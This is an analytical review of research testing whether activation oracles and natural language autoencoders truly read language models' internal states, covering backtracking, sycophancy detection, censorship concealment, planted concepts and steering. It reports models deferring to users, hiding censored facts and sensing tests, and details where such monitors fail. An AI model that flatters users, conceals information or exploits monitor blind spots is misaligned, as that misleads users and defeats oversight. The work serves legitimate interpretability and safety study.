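Reasoning models often stop and reconsider, typically with the word "Wait". This is called backtracking, and the target may do it because it has noticed an error. Jakkli and colleagues had Qwen write 2,000 solutions to arithmetic problems and collected 2,300 places where it backtracked or changed its approach and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one, Qwen concludes that the result is −4006 and then decides to verify the last step.

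The team gave the oracle the activations of a few tokens around the change, such as "-4006.", and asked whether the model was missing information, uncertain, or considering alternatives. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers (230) were correct and specific. The team then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or 4 percent of the total.

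As a further check, they gave a language model only the words at the extraction point, and it answered none of 181 cases correctly. When they also gave it the user's prompt, it answered 51 correctly. They write that the oracle outperformed both baselines but don't give its score on the same 181 cases, so the size of its lead is unknown.

The matched-words version started from cases the oracle had answered correctly. The team edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake but kept the words at the extraction point identical. The edited solutions were often unusable because Qwen stopped backtracking or backtracked for an unrelated reason. In the 15 edited solutions they report, the oracle gave the new reason in 8, kept its old answer in 5, and changed to another wrong answer in 2. All 8 correct answers repeated a keyword from just before the extraction point.

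One of these cases concerns 17 × 23 = 391. In the original, Qwen confirms the product with the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b². In the edited version, it instead checks the last digit and writes that this covers only the units digit. The oracle received the activations of ". Wait," both times, but it described the use of algebraic identities for the original and uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit" for the edited version.

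The words at the extraction point were the same, so the oracle must have used the activations to change its answer. But it could have recovered "units digit" from the activations as nearby text, because the experiment kept only two or three tokens the same and the revealing words came immediately before those tokens.

The 8 updates shouldn't be counted as failures, though, because the reason for a second thought often appears in the previous sentence. A perfect reader of Qwen's state would then use the same words as a reader that copies the text. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that a nearby word may just be the easiest answer, and that they did not filter the edited solutions for text inversion. A better test would place a long neutral passage, identical in both versions, between the mistake and the extraction point. It would also have to use real mistakes. In the multiplication example,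 391 is correct in both versions, and only the method of checking it changes.

### Predicting a number and detecting flattery

Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could predict the result of a calculation before Qwen wrote any of it. They switched off Qwen's written reasoning and gave the oracle the activations of either the whole prompt or the control tokens that open Qwen's turn. These tokens are the same for every problem.

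The oracle gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem, and it failed even on 1 + 1. When asked whether the model was about to produce a number, it output "the number 10" for each of four expressions with the values −8369, 909, 2408 and 138. A second question mostly produced 12, and once 123456789.

Qwen may not have computed the answers to the long expressions yet, which would leave the oracle no result to read. One of them combines negative numbers with remainders, which is hard to do in a single pass through the network. This explanation doesn't work for 1 + 1. The team also mentions the possibility, which they did not test, that the correct number was high on the oracle's list of likely answers but a constant bias towards 10 hid it. Such a hidden signal would not help an auditor who reads only the oracle's text.

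In their sycophancy test, the flaw is in how the target reaches its answer, because it adopts the user's opinion instead of giving its own. The team took moral dilemmas from Scruples, a dataset of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They found about 200 for which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's answer, then selected 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without. Qwen answered A without the hint and B with it, and its written reasoning supported B without mentioning the user.

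The oracle received activations from many positions and questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" It showed little signal at most positions. Its AUC for separating sycophantic answers from the others was 0.60 when it was given the activations of Qwen's entire turn. Its AUC for predicting A or B was 0.55 from the tokens just before the response. The post's summary gives "around 0.55" for detecting sycophancy, which is apparently the figure for predicting A or B. The workshop abstract says only that the oracle could not reliably tell the cases apart.

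These values are very uncertain. If each of the 20 prompts contributed one item, the standard error of an AUC at chance level would be

√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 10)) ≈ 0.13

so 0.60 is less than one standard error above chance.

A probe on the same activations reached an AUC of 0.77, but this is weak evidence that the oracle missed a readable signal. The team scored the probe on its own training data and warns that it may have memorised the examples. The probe could also have succeeded by recognising an argument for B, since every sycophantic answer in the set is B and every other answer is A, or by detecting the hint, which only the sycophantic prompts contain. The oracle could have used either shortcut too, which makes its poor performance more striking.

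### Answers without activations

Jakkli and colleagues had shown in earlier work that Qwen3 32B knows facts about topics censored in China but lies about them or refuses to discuss them. They hoped that an oracle could reveal what Qwen was hiding. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, however, and has learned the same facts. They therefore ran it with and without activations, and also gave an ordinary copy of Qwen the text of the conversation. The table shows how many of three answers detected censorship:

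| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persecution of Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen Square in 1989 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Detention of Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The oracle detected censorship in 7 of 9 answers without activations and in 5 of 9 with them. Nine answers are too few to show that activations made it worse, but they plainly weren't necessary. A question like "is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?" names the topic, so the oracle can answer yes from what it learned about that topic in training. The team suspects that training the oracle to answer questions about hidden instructions also weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen, which would make it more likely than Qwen to state information both models learned.

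An oracle's report that a model is concealing something can thus be true even when it comes entirely from the oracle's own weights. Li and colleagues found the same with facts about invented people. The workshop version recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

### Where the oracle did better

The oracle succeeded when the team changed Qwen's state directly. They added a vector for the concept "pirate" to Qwen's activations at strengths from 0 to 1. At 0.5 Qwen wrote like a pirate, and at 1 it produced only a string of fours. At 0.15, its reply to a question about its day was nearly the same as without the vector, and a language model that read the reply detected no change. The oracle's answers, however, mentioned "the mysteries of the sea" and described the cheerful, mischievous behaviour as unusual.

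Here the words nearly matched, but the states differed, and the oracle detected the difference. This is close to what the read-time account describes, since the team had put the concept in the internal state. However, this is only one concept, and "pirate" is a theme the oracle can name without comparing anything, whereas detecting a wrong product requires comparing two numbers. The team suspects that oracles do well on models with deliberately trained quirks for a similar reason, because the training may add a strong, constant vector to the activations.

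The oracle also answered multiple-choice questions about 15 backtracking points. For each point, a language model wrote four possible descriptions of what was happening. The oracle chose the right one 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that saw only the words at the extraction point, such as ". Wait". That is a difference of about three questions out of 15. In one case, Qwen had just obtained both 168 and 840 and asked which was correct, and the right option was that it was uncertain between two conflicting results. The oracle could have chosen that option by recovering only Qwen's question from the activations.

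Part of the benefit may come from having specific options. A judge model rated 49.4 percent of the oracle's responses to open questions as vague, across 77 points in 33 solutions. A typical vague response was that the model is uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any arithmetic problem. Such an answer can be correct for both versions of a matched pair without being informative about either. More specific answers were often false. When Qwen was counting ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

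The oracle's skill at recovering text was more consistent. In Qwen's reasoning, it predicted the next tokens with an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct tokens) of 0.38, while a language model given the same words scored 0.30. For previous tokens, the oracle scored 0.45 and the language model 0.20. So the oracle recovered earlier text from the activations much better than a model could guess it, which text inversion requires.

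### Does the scoring hide a signal?

Bauer and colleagues, who set out to fix the problems in the Jakkli study, argue that its near-chance results on tasks such as sycophancy are largely an artefact of calibration. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 for every sycophantic answer and 0.1 for every other answer. It always answers "No", so its accuracy on a balanced set is 50 percent. But its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, so its AUC is 1. On Bauer and colleagues' own sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. They also found that AUC depends much less than accuracy on how the question is worded.

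This is sound advice, but it isn't enough to dismiss the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs of 0.55 and 0.60. The explanation could still apply if they calculated these from the oracle's written answers instead of its probabilities, but the post doesn't state which they used. When the only scores are "Yes" and "No", the AUC is the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, so an oracle that always answers "No" gets 0.5. The difference may equally come from the small sample, the choice of dilemmas or the positions of the activations.

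A default "No" also doesn't explain the missing-information test, in which the oracle reported missing information more than half the time even when nothing was missing. The scoring objection applies differently here, since the 53 matching classifications could hide small, consistent changes in probability. Comparing the probabilities within each pair would show whether they do.

A larger test confirms that oracles provide some information about bad behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes 1,500 sycophancy items built on the scheme of Bauer and colleagues, along with tests for lying, reward hacking and other faults. It scores each method by the probabilities of the possible answers. An activation oracle for Qwen3.6-27B had a mean AUC of 0.796 over five evaluations, while a more capable model that only read the transcripts had 0.828. The oracle did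 well above chance, but its average is no evidence that it found anything the text didn't reveal.

The second part of the reply is that the oracle explains more accurately when it receives more activations. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues rated the correctness of the original oracle's explanations on a scale up to 5. The average was 1.26 with only the final token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50 tokens. With about 20 tokens, the oracle matched Qwen3-8B reading the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. They therefore recommend using at least 20 tokens, and report that false details become rarer roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied.

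This criticism applies to the backtracking tests in the earlier study, which supplied only a few tokens, but not to the sycophancy test, where the oracle had Qwen's whole turn and reached only 0.60. A longer window also makes text inversion easier, since Li and colleagues could rebuild a text almost perfectly from all its activations but barely at all from the last one. A matched-words test would need all 20 or 50 tokens in the window to be identical, with the revealing words before them.

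Their third suggestion is to sample several answers and trust only those that agree. In a task where the oracle must find a secret word that the target avoids saying, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When at least 8 of 10 samples had to agree, 19.4 percent of the items remained, and the answers to those were right 94.3 percent of the time. Requiring agreement filters out random guesses but not a constant bias, because an oracle that answers "10" to every arithmetic problem would give the same answer in every sample.

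### A benchmark built to resist text inversion

Bauer and colleagues also released AObench, a set of tests for what a good oracle should be able to do. They require each question to be answerable from the activations and hard for a model that only reads the text, and they advise researchers to check the second requirement explicitly. In the workshop version of their paper, they call the corresponding principles for training data "solvability" and "targetedness".

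One of the benchmark's tasks interrupts the target while it is reasoning about a multiple-choice exam question. The goal is to determine which answer it would give if it had to respond immediately. In another task, the goal is to determine whether the target is about to revise its reasoning. In both, the text up to that point doesn't state the answer. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle on questions based on the same idea.

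How hard a question is to answer from the text depends on the reader, and a copy of the target model can recompute the activations from that text. As a control, Bauer and colleagues trained such a copy on the same objective as the oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this control only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they write, oracles would still help establish whether a specific activation contains some information, but would have no advantage for monitoring.

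In the "Not Just Reading Tokens" task, the oracle receives activations of the same tokens from different contexts and is scored on whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues regard this as a relatively clean test and report a significant improvement with their new training. But an oracle could be sensitive to its activations and still give a different wrong answer for each context. For flaws, the score should therefore also depend on whether the oracle assigns the flaw to the right context.

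Two summary scores measure the faults that Jakkli and colleagues criticized, and higher is better for both. The score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent with the improvements. The score for specificity, adjusted so that chance is 0, rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so the oracle is less vague but still far from specific. At one stage it hallucinated more, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to the oracle starting to make definite claims that a judge can mark as false. They also caution that judge models are unreliable on open answers.

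The hallucination score averages four tasks. In one of them, the oracle receives the activations from an equation and has to report the numbers in it. That task only requires recovering the text, whereas Jakkli and colleagues asked for a result that the text did not contain. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect better text inversion.

### Harder tasks and linear probes

Oracles would have a better chance of proving useful on tasks where reading the text often fails. In March 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine such tasks about a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. They include predicting whether the model will soon stop reasoning and detecting whether it has deferred to the user. The abstract of the later workshop version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, reports that human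 reviewers and leading language models often did no better than chance.

Ivanova and colleagues' sycophancy task avoids the shortcuts in the 20-prompt set. All the reasoning to be judged comes from prompts in which the user states an opinion, so detecting a hint doesn't help. Users push towards "wrong" in some versions and "not wrong" in others, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the label. The researchers ran each dilemma 50 times with the opinion and 50 times without. They labelled an answer sycophantic if it agreed with the user, the opinion raised agreement on that dilemma by more than 30 percentage points, and the model rarely gave that answer without the opinion.

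Each method's score is the share of positive cases it found times the share of negative cases it correctly rejected. Random guessing scores 0.25, and always answering "No" scores 0. On new dilemmas of the same kind, linear probes scored 0.809 and GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning after seeing a few examples, scored 0.825. When the task changed to judging whether Reddit comments were sarcastic, both fell to about chance.

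The model's uncertainty may explain part of the initial success. Ivanova and colleagues measured this uncertainty by forcing the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning, and found that it was usually less certain in the sycophantic cases. This measure alone had an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm task. A probe or an oracle that detects hesitation can therefore appear to detect sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues' AUC of 0.83 also came from Scruples dilemmas, so their oracle may have had the same shortcut.

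Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on the tasks of Ivanova and colleagues. The oracles quite consistently matched linear probes but never significantly exceeded them. If the oracles had been drawing conclusions from clues that a probe's weighted sum can't combine, they should sometimes have done better, so the result fits the view that they mostly read what was already linearly decodable. But the oracles and probes learned from the same labels, and both could have relied on the model's hesitation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare the two methods on items where hesitation and sycophancy don't occur together.

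## What happens when the activations are planted or edited?

With natural flaws, researchers have to infer what the target represents from its prompt and answers. They can avoid part of this problem by changing the internal state themselves. In a planting experiment, they add a known vector, such as one for "bread", to a model's activations and check whether a report on those activations mentions bread. In an editing experiment, such as the earlier one that replaced "reward" with "penalty", they change a claim in a reader's description, steer the target accordingly and check whether the target's behaviour changes to match the edit.

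### Planting a concept

The best-known planting experiments have no separate reader. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in Anthropic's Claude models and asked the same models about them. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

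v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Lindsey told the model that thoughts might be injected into its activations and asked whether it detected one. He added the concept vector at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. A reply counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

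With 50 randomly selected words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. A typical setting would give a lower rate. When Lindsey injected nothing, the production models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 percent. But some variants trained to avoid refusals had a high rate of false alarms.

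Lindsey checked whether the vectors just made the model more likely to say yes by injecting them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers no to. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also checked whether the vector made the model more likely to talk about bread, so that it claimed to detect a thought because that was the easiest way to bring bread up. In this test, the prompt let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials.

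Opus detected random vectors less often than concept vectors. It detected none until their length matched that of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and only 9 in 100 at that length. The words it reported for them had no discernible pattern, so a model may detect a change in its activations and then invent the content.

### What the timing of a report rules out

A planted concept can also affect what the model writes. If the model has already written two sentences about loaves, it can read them and conclude that something is pushing it towards bread. The conclusion would be correct, but the model would have inferred it from its own text.

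Lindsey's timing argument excludes this explanation for the successful trials. In these, the model reports at the start of its reply that it notices an injected thought, before the concept has appeared in its output. In the control trials, it says that it doesn't detect one. The model has processed the same text in both cases up to the first word where the replies differ. Only the activations differ, so they must have caused the different reports.

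The argument is sound, but it applies to the claim of detection more than to the name of the concept. The model names the concept later, while the vector is still acting on every new token, and Lindsey finds it unsurprising that a steered model goes on to talk about the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". They needed fewer tokens to detect the injection than to name the right concept, and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. A correct name is therefore more likely to come after other text, from which the model might have inferred it.

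A model's written denial isn't good evidence that nothing was planted, either. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied the injection, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percent. The model's guesses among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected one, compared with a maximum of about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) if the concepts were equally common.

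The timing argument is much weaker for natural flaws. The text in Lindsey's prompt contains no clue about bread, so a model that names bread must have got it from the planted vector. But if a target has processed "17 × 23 = 401", its activations contain the clues to the error, and a reader's layers can combine them before it writes its first word. Timing therefore rules out inference from text the reader has already written, but not inference within a single pass through the network.

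Planted vectors are also unusual. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter them in training, and suggests that a model may have a mechanism that responds when activations deviate from those expected in context. A wrong product in ordinary text may not cause such a deviation, and it is harder to detect than a single theme such as "bread" or the "pirate" of the earlier steering test.

The argument is also hard to apply to a natural language autoencoder's descriptions. These usually begin with the text's format or genre and make specific claims only after several dozen words, and by then the verbalizer could have inferred something from what it had already written.

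### Did the model mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a natural flaw because the model has to detect a mismatch. Lindsey gives the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind, but puts an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. In the next turn, he asks whether it meant to say that word. The model normally apologises and calls the word an accident.

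The model could reach this conclusion by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by consulting what it had stored earlier, when it was preparing to answer. These routes resemble the reason-time and read-time accounts. To separate them, Lindsey planted the vector for "bread" in the activations before the forced word, leaving the text unchanged. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 apologised significantly less often when the vector was planted at layers slightly past the middle of the network. It even made up reasons why bread had come to mind. Planting the same vector after the forced word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

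The model therefore relied partly on its earlier state when it judged whether the word was a mistake. If it had only reread the words, changing that state would have made no difference. This shows that a language model can use stored activations to detect a mismatch, even when it could have worked the mismatch out again. The result may not extend to activation-reading models, because here the model judged its own output with access to the whole conversation.

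### Planting a belief for a separate reader

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used planting to test a separate reader, their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They took the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracted those for a matched control prompt. They added or subtracted the resulting vectors at every layer while Opus responded to evaluations, and measured how often the NLA's descriptions of those responses showed awareness of a test. Adding the vectors increased this rate and subtracting them decreased it in all six evaluations, even on exam-style benchmarks where Opus never mentioned being tested.

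The subtraction results are more informative. The forum comment about the blackmail test described a hypothetical oracle that would keep reporting a test after steering had removed that concept. In three alignment evaluations where the NLA's reports had been common enough to measure, they instead became steadily rarer as the team subtracted more of the vector. The reports must therefore have depended at least partly on the direction the team changed.

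But steering can also change what Opus writes, and the NLA received activations from those responses, so the clues in the text may have changed too. A stricter version would have Opus process the same prewritten response with and without the vector. For the positive half, the NLA only had to translate a concept the team had placed in the activations, not find a belief Opus had formed itself.

### Editing a rhyme

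Editing starts from what the reader has written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and used the NLA to describe the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus had already planned to end the next line with that word. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor, AR, then turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the team added their difference to the activation h at the line break:

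Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. When α was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". In one sample, the hunger was that of "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The team suggests that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be reconstructed imperfectly.

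The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector may simply make Opus more likely to say "mouse" in any context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and cite their reward-to-penalty edit, which did not name the desired output.

Both edits have a second difficulty. The vector Δ comes from two texts and the reconstructor, so someone who had never looked at the activation could produce a similar one. They could guess that a line about a carrot would lead to a rabbit, write a description saying so, and edit it. A successful edit shows that the reconstructor turns words into directions that influence Opus. To show that the *verbalizer* read the rabbit from the activation, the team would also have to edit descriptions written from the text alone and find that those edits work less well.

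### False claims in the descriptions

The rabbit description also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. NLAs often confabulate like this. To measure when they do, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract each checkable claim and compare it with the text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a Joseon dynasty chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

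The team tested two ways of identifying the true claims. First, they deleted a claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but results for individual descriptions were so noisy that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim. Second, they compared descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since true claims were more likely to appear in several of them.

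Both tests covered only claims about the input, because a claim such as "the model knows the result is wrong" can't be checked against the text. Repetition is also less helpful for inferred flaws, because neighbouring activations can carry the same clues and lead the verbalizer to the same inference each time. Some true claims also shouldn't recur. In the rigged-tool case, references to deception at a single token would fit either a momentary reaction or a stray confabulation.

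### Maths problems without written reasoning

*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026) is the closest test on errors that nobody planted. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B about 900 competition problems, mostly at the level of American middle schools and Hungarian high schools. The models had to answer immediately, so any reasoning had to happen inside the network. Publicly released NLAs described each model's activation at the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the layers.

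Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description. An answer counted as mentioned if it appeared anywhere in the description, and as singled out if a reader could tell with reasonable confidence that the model would give it. The Qwen descriptions were of little use. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems, with these results:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **When the model was right (45 problems)** | | |
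| Its answer is mentioned | 84% | 78% |
| Its answer is singled out | 42% | 44% |
| Some reasoning towards it is at least hinted at | 76% | 60% |
| **When the model was wrong (78 problems)** | | |
| Its answer is mentioned | 47% | 38% |
| Its answer is singled out | 0% | 10% |
| Some reasoning towards it is at least hinted at | 14% | 21% |
| The correct answer is mentioned | 24% | 10% |

The descriptions often list half a dozen candidate numbers, so some will mention the answer by chance. Counting how often a description mentions the answer to a *different* problem would show how common this is.

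The reason-time account predicts this difference between right and wrong answers. A verbalizer that recovers the problem and solves it will tend to give the correct answer, whatever the target is about to say. But the read-time account can explain the difference too. When the target can solve a problem, it may compute the answer early, while a wrong answer may be a guess that it forms only in its last layers.

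The researchers' probes offer some support for the idea that Gemma decides its answer late. At the last layer, a linear probe predicted the first token of Gemma's answer about 80 percent of the time. At the layer the NLA reads, a linear probe did no better than always predicting "1", which was right 35 percent of the time. The researchers had little data for these probes, so the negative result is tentative. If it holds, the correct answers in Gemma's descriptions could not be read linearly from that layer, and the verbalizer must have decoded them nonlinearly or worked them out.

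Some details suggest that the verbalizer reads values from the activations. One problem asks how many diagonals an octagon has. Descriptions contain the formula n(n − 3)/2 from layer 38 onward and the answer, 20, from layer 39 onward. A verbalizer that had recovered the words "diagonals" and "octagon" could have written the formula and the answer from the start, so their appearance at successive layers may reflect progress in Gemma's own computation. The researchers also note that the descriptions reproduce the problems so poorly that the verbalizer seems unlikely to get intermediate values by re-solving them. But they add that it may recover more of a problem than it writes down, in which case the values may be "computed by it rather than 'read' by it".

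### The Carmichael error

The descriptions very rarely identified actual mistakes. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers across the full set. The description at least hinted at a mistake that might explain the answer in 3.5 percent of these cases, and it identified one with reasonable confidence in only 2 cases. The graders agreed less on this question than on any other, so the 3.5 percent figure is uncertain.

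The better of the two cases is problem 549, which asks for the smallest positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561. The correct answer is 6, because 2⁶ − 1 = 63 = 7 × 9 and 2⁶ + 1 = 65 = 5 × 13.

The number 561 is the smallest Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a standard primality test. Gemma's description mentioned "composite numbers with Carmichael properties" and the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime (a broader term for composites that pass such tests). It didn't mention 561, and the answers it suggested included 6, the correct one. Still, the description explains an answer that would otherwise look bizarre, and the word "Carmichael" isn't in the problem. Descriptions at two earlier tokens also mentioned Carmichael numbers.

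The researchers then edited the description, replacing the phrases about pseudoprimes and Carmichael properties with phrases about powers of two that have composite neighbours. They steered Gemma with the difference between the two reconstructions, and its answer changed to 6. By itself, this looks like strong evidence that the description was right about the cause of the error.

Further tests make this evidence much less convincing. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without seeing the description. When the researchers gave Gemma the problem and its wrong answer and asked it to invent descriptions, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10. The verbalizer is a trained copy of Gemma, so if it recovered the gist of the problem from the activation, it could have made the same false association on its own. The invention test doesn't quite show this, because the prompt included the number 561,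 which is a strong hint. A closer control would give Gemma only the problem, without the answer.

The steering result is weak for another reason. The researchers selected 65 problems whose descriptions contained an irrelevant idea that they could easily edit out. When they steered problem 549 with the vectors from other problems in this set, Gemma gave the right answer 17 percent of the time. Since about one in six unrelated vectors corrects the error, the success of the right vector can raise the odds that the description had found the cause by a factor of about six at most. Across the whole set there was no sign of any such advantage:

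| Steering vector | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| From the problem's own edited description | 11 of 65 |
| From a random other problem in the set | 10 of 65 |

The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they don't seem to share a common "mistake" component. Apparently, disturbing Gemma's activation in almost any way is often enough. The edit in problem 549 removed an error but also inserted a correct account of what the problem asks. Replacing the Carmichael phrases with something neutral would have tested more directly whether they described the cause.

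In the second case, Gemma had to find the largest integer x for which (12 − x) ÷ 3x is a non-negative integer. It answered 4 instead of 12, and the description included the reasoning that 3x divides 12, which does lead to 4. Editing that phrase changed the first token of Gemma's answer, but the complete answer was still wrong.

### Could the descriptions be guesses?

The researchers looked for a more general way to rule out confabulation. If the reconstructor could rebuild activations more accurately from the real descriptions than from any description someone could invent from the problem text, the real descriptions would have to contain more than a good guess. The researchers measured the error as 1 − FVE, with the average direction across the maths problems as the baseline. A value of 1 means that the NLA does no better than using that average direction for every problem.

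Qwen's NLA did worse than the rock baseline. After a later correction for a constant offset, more than three quarters of its reconstructions for the easiest problems beat the average, so a fixed bias caused much of the error. Another test used variants of a single problem in which only the price of a can of soup changed. All three NLAs did worse than the rock baseline on this test, although Gemma's still reflected the differences to some extent. These results are compatible with the much better scores that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, because activations differ far more across ordinary text than between two versions of a soup problem. But an arithmetic flaw often makes a similarly small difference, so the activations for 17 × 23 = 401 and 17 × 23 = 391 may be closer together than the NLA's typical error.

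Next, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten examples of real descriptions and asked it to invent more from the problem statements alone. A single invented description usually rebuilt the activation less well than the verbalizer's did, but the best of ten rebuilt it just as well. The test therefore could not rule out that the verbalizer had only guessed the problem and elaborated on it.

The result doesn't show that the verbalizer confabulated, either. The best of ten invented descriptions isn't a purely blind guess, because choosing it requires the true activation and can add up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information about that activation. Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't by itself show that a description reports the target's reasoning. If the description contained the whole prompt, someone could in principle run the target on it and rebuild the activation exactly. The researchers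 suggest measuring how many invented descriptions it takes to match a real one. If the number were very large, and the text contained no hidden code between verbalizer and reconstructor, guessing would be an implausible explanation.

The study's appendix contains a clearer case of reason-time behaviour, from an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B. When the oracle received the activations of the problem text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer, and did so about as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. An oracle that reported Qwen's own calculation should have reported the errors too. Without those activations, the oracle sometimes fluently solved a different problem. When Qwen was asked to divide 128 students into teams of at most eight, it correctly answered 16, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into groups of eight and arrived at 4.

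These results don't show that the models' activations contained their mistakes. The researchers caution that models of this size may do little interesting reasoning without writing it down. If Gemma guessed an answer, even a perfect activation reader would have no mistake to report.

### Would a different reward help?

An NLA may also leave out a flaw that its activation contains, because its training rewards only reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested whether descriptions reveal that outside pressure changed a model's answer. In one condition, the prompt claimed that most people in a survey had chosen one particular option. Sood asked every question with and without the pressure, and counted the model as swayed if its answer moved to the suggested option.

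For a Qwen model in the survey condition, a text classifier given the NLA's descriptions predicted whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUROC of only 0.577. A linear probe on the same activations, taken at the end of the prompt, scored 0.859, so the descriptions had left out a signal that was easy to decode. In the conditions where a fictional person stated an opinion, the probe scored less than 0.1 higher than the classifier.

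Sood then edited 200 descriptions for each of two NLAs, making one version with a statement that the user's opinion had influenced the model, one with a statement that it had not, and one with an irrelevant sentence. The true statement helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, and both made the reconstruction worse than the irrelevant sentence did. Sood attributes this to training, which never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting the influence. That is plausible, but the test used a dataset in which the descriptions already predicted the influence fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.829 or more. An explicit statement may have given the reconstructor little new information, or its wording may have been too unfamiliar to be useful.

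A later forum post proposes adding a score, g, to the reward so that it also favours accurate details. The score is the share of names, numbers and similar details in the NLA's description that appear in the text that produced the activation. In the post's experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, g rose from 0.124 to 0.417 over 800 further training steps, while reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained, stayed at about 0.42. The experiment covers only one model, and g counts only exact matches.

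The new reward could help an auditor who has to sort through invented names, but it could also make flaws harder to read. Suppose the target has read "17 × 23 = 401" and worked out that the product is 391. A description that mentions 17, 23 and 391 gets a g of 2/3, because 391 isn't in the text. If it gives the false 401 instead of 391, it gets a 1. The reward therefore encourages the verbalizer to repeat the input and penalises it for reporting a number that appears only in the target's own calculation. The statement "the result is wrong" doesn't affect g, because it has no name or number to check. Rewarding the verbalizer for reading flaws would require a separate measure of what the target represents, such as a probe validated on matched inputs.

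## What if the flaw was trained into the model?

A wrong product or a missing fact leaves clues in the text, so a reader that recovers the text can infer the flaw from it. A fault in the target's weights allows a cleaner test. Researchers can fine-tune copies of one model to have different faults and give every copy the same neutral prompt. The text then can't reveal which fault a copy has, but the activations can, because they depend on the weights as well as the text. A reader that names the right fault must have used the activations or made a lucky guess.

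Researchers can measure the luck. Let P(i | j) be how often the reader names fault i when it receives activations from a model with fault j. The evidence that it recognises fault i is then

S(i) = P(i | i) − average of P(i | j) over the other models j

If a reader reports that every model gives risky financial advice, its S for that fault is 0, even though the report is correct for the one model that does.

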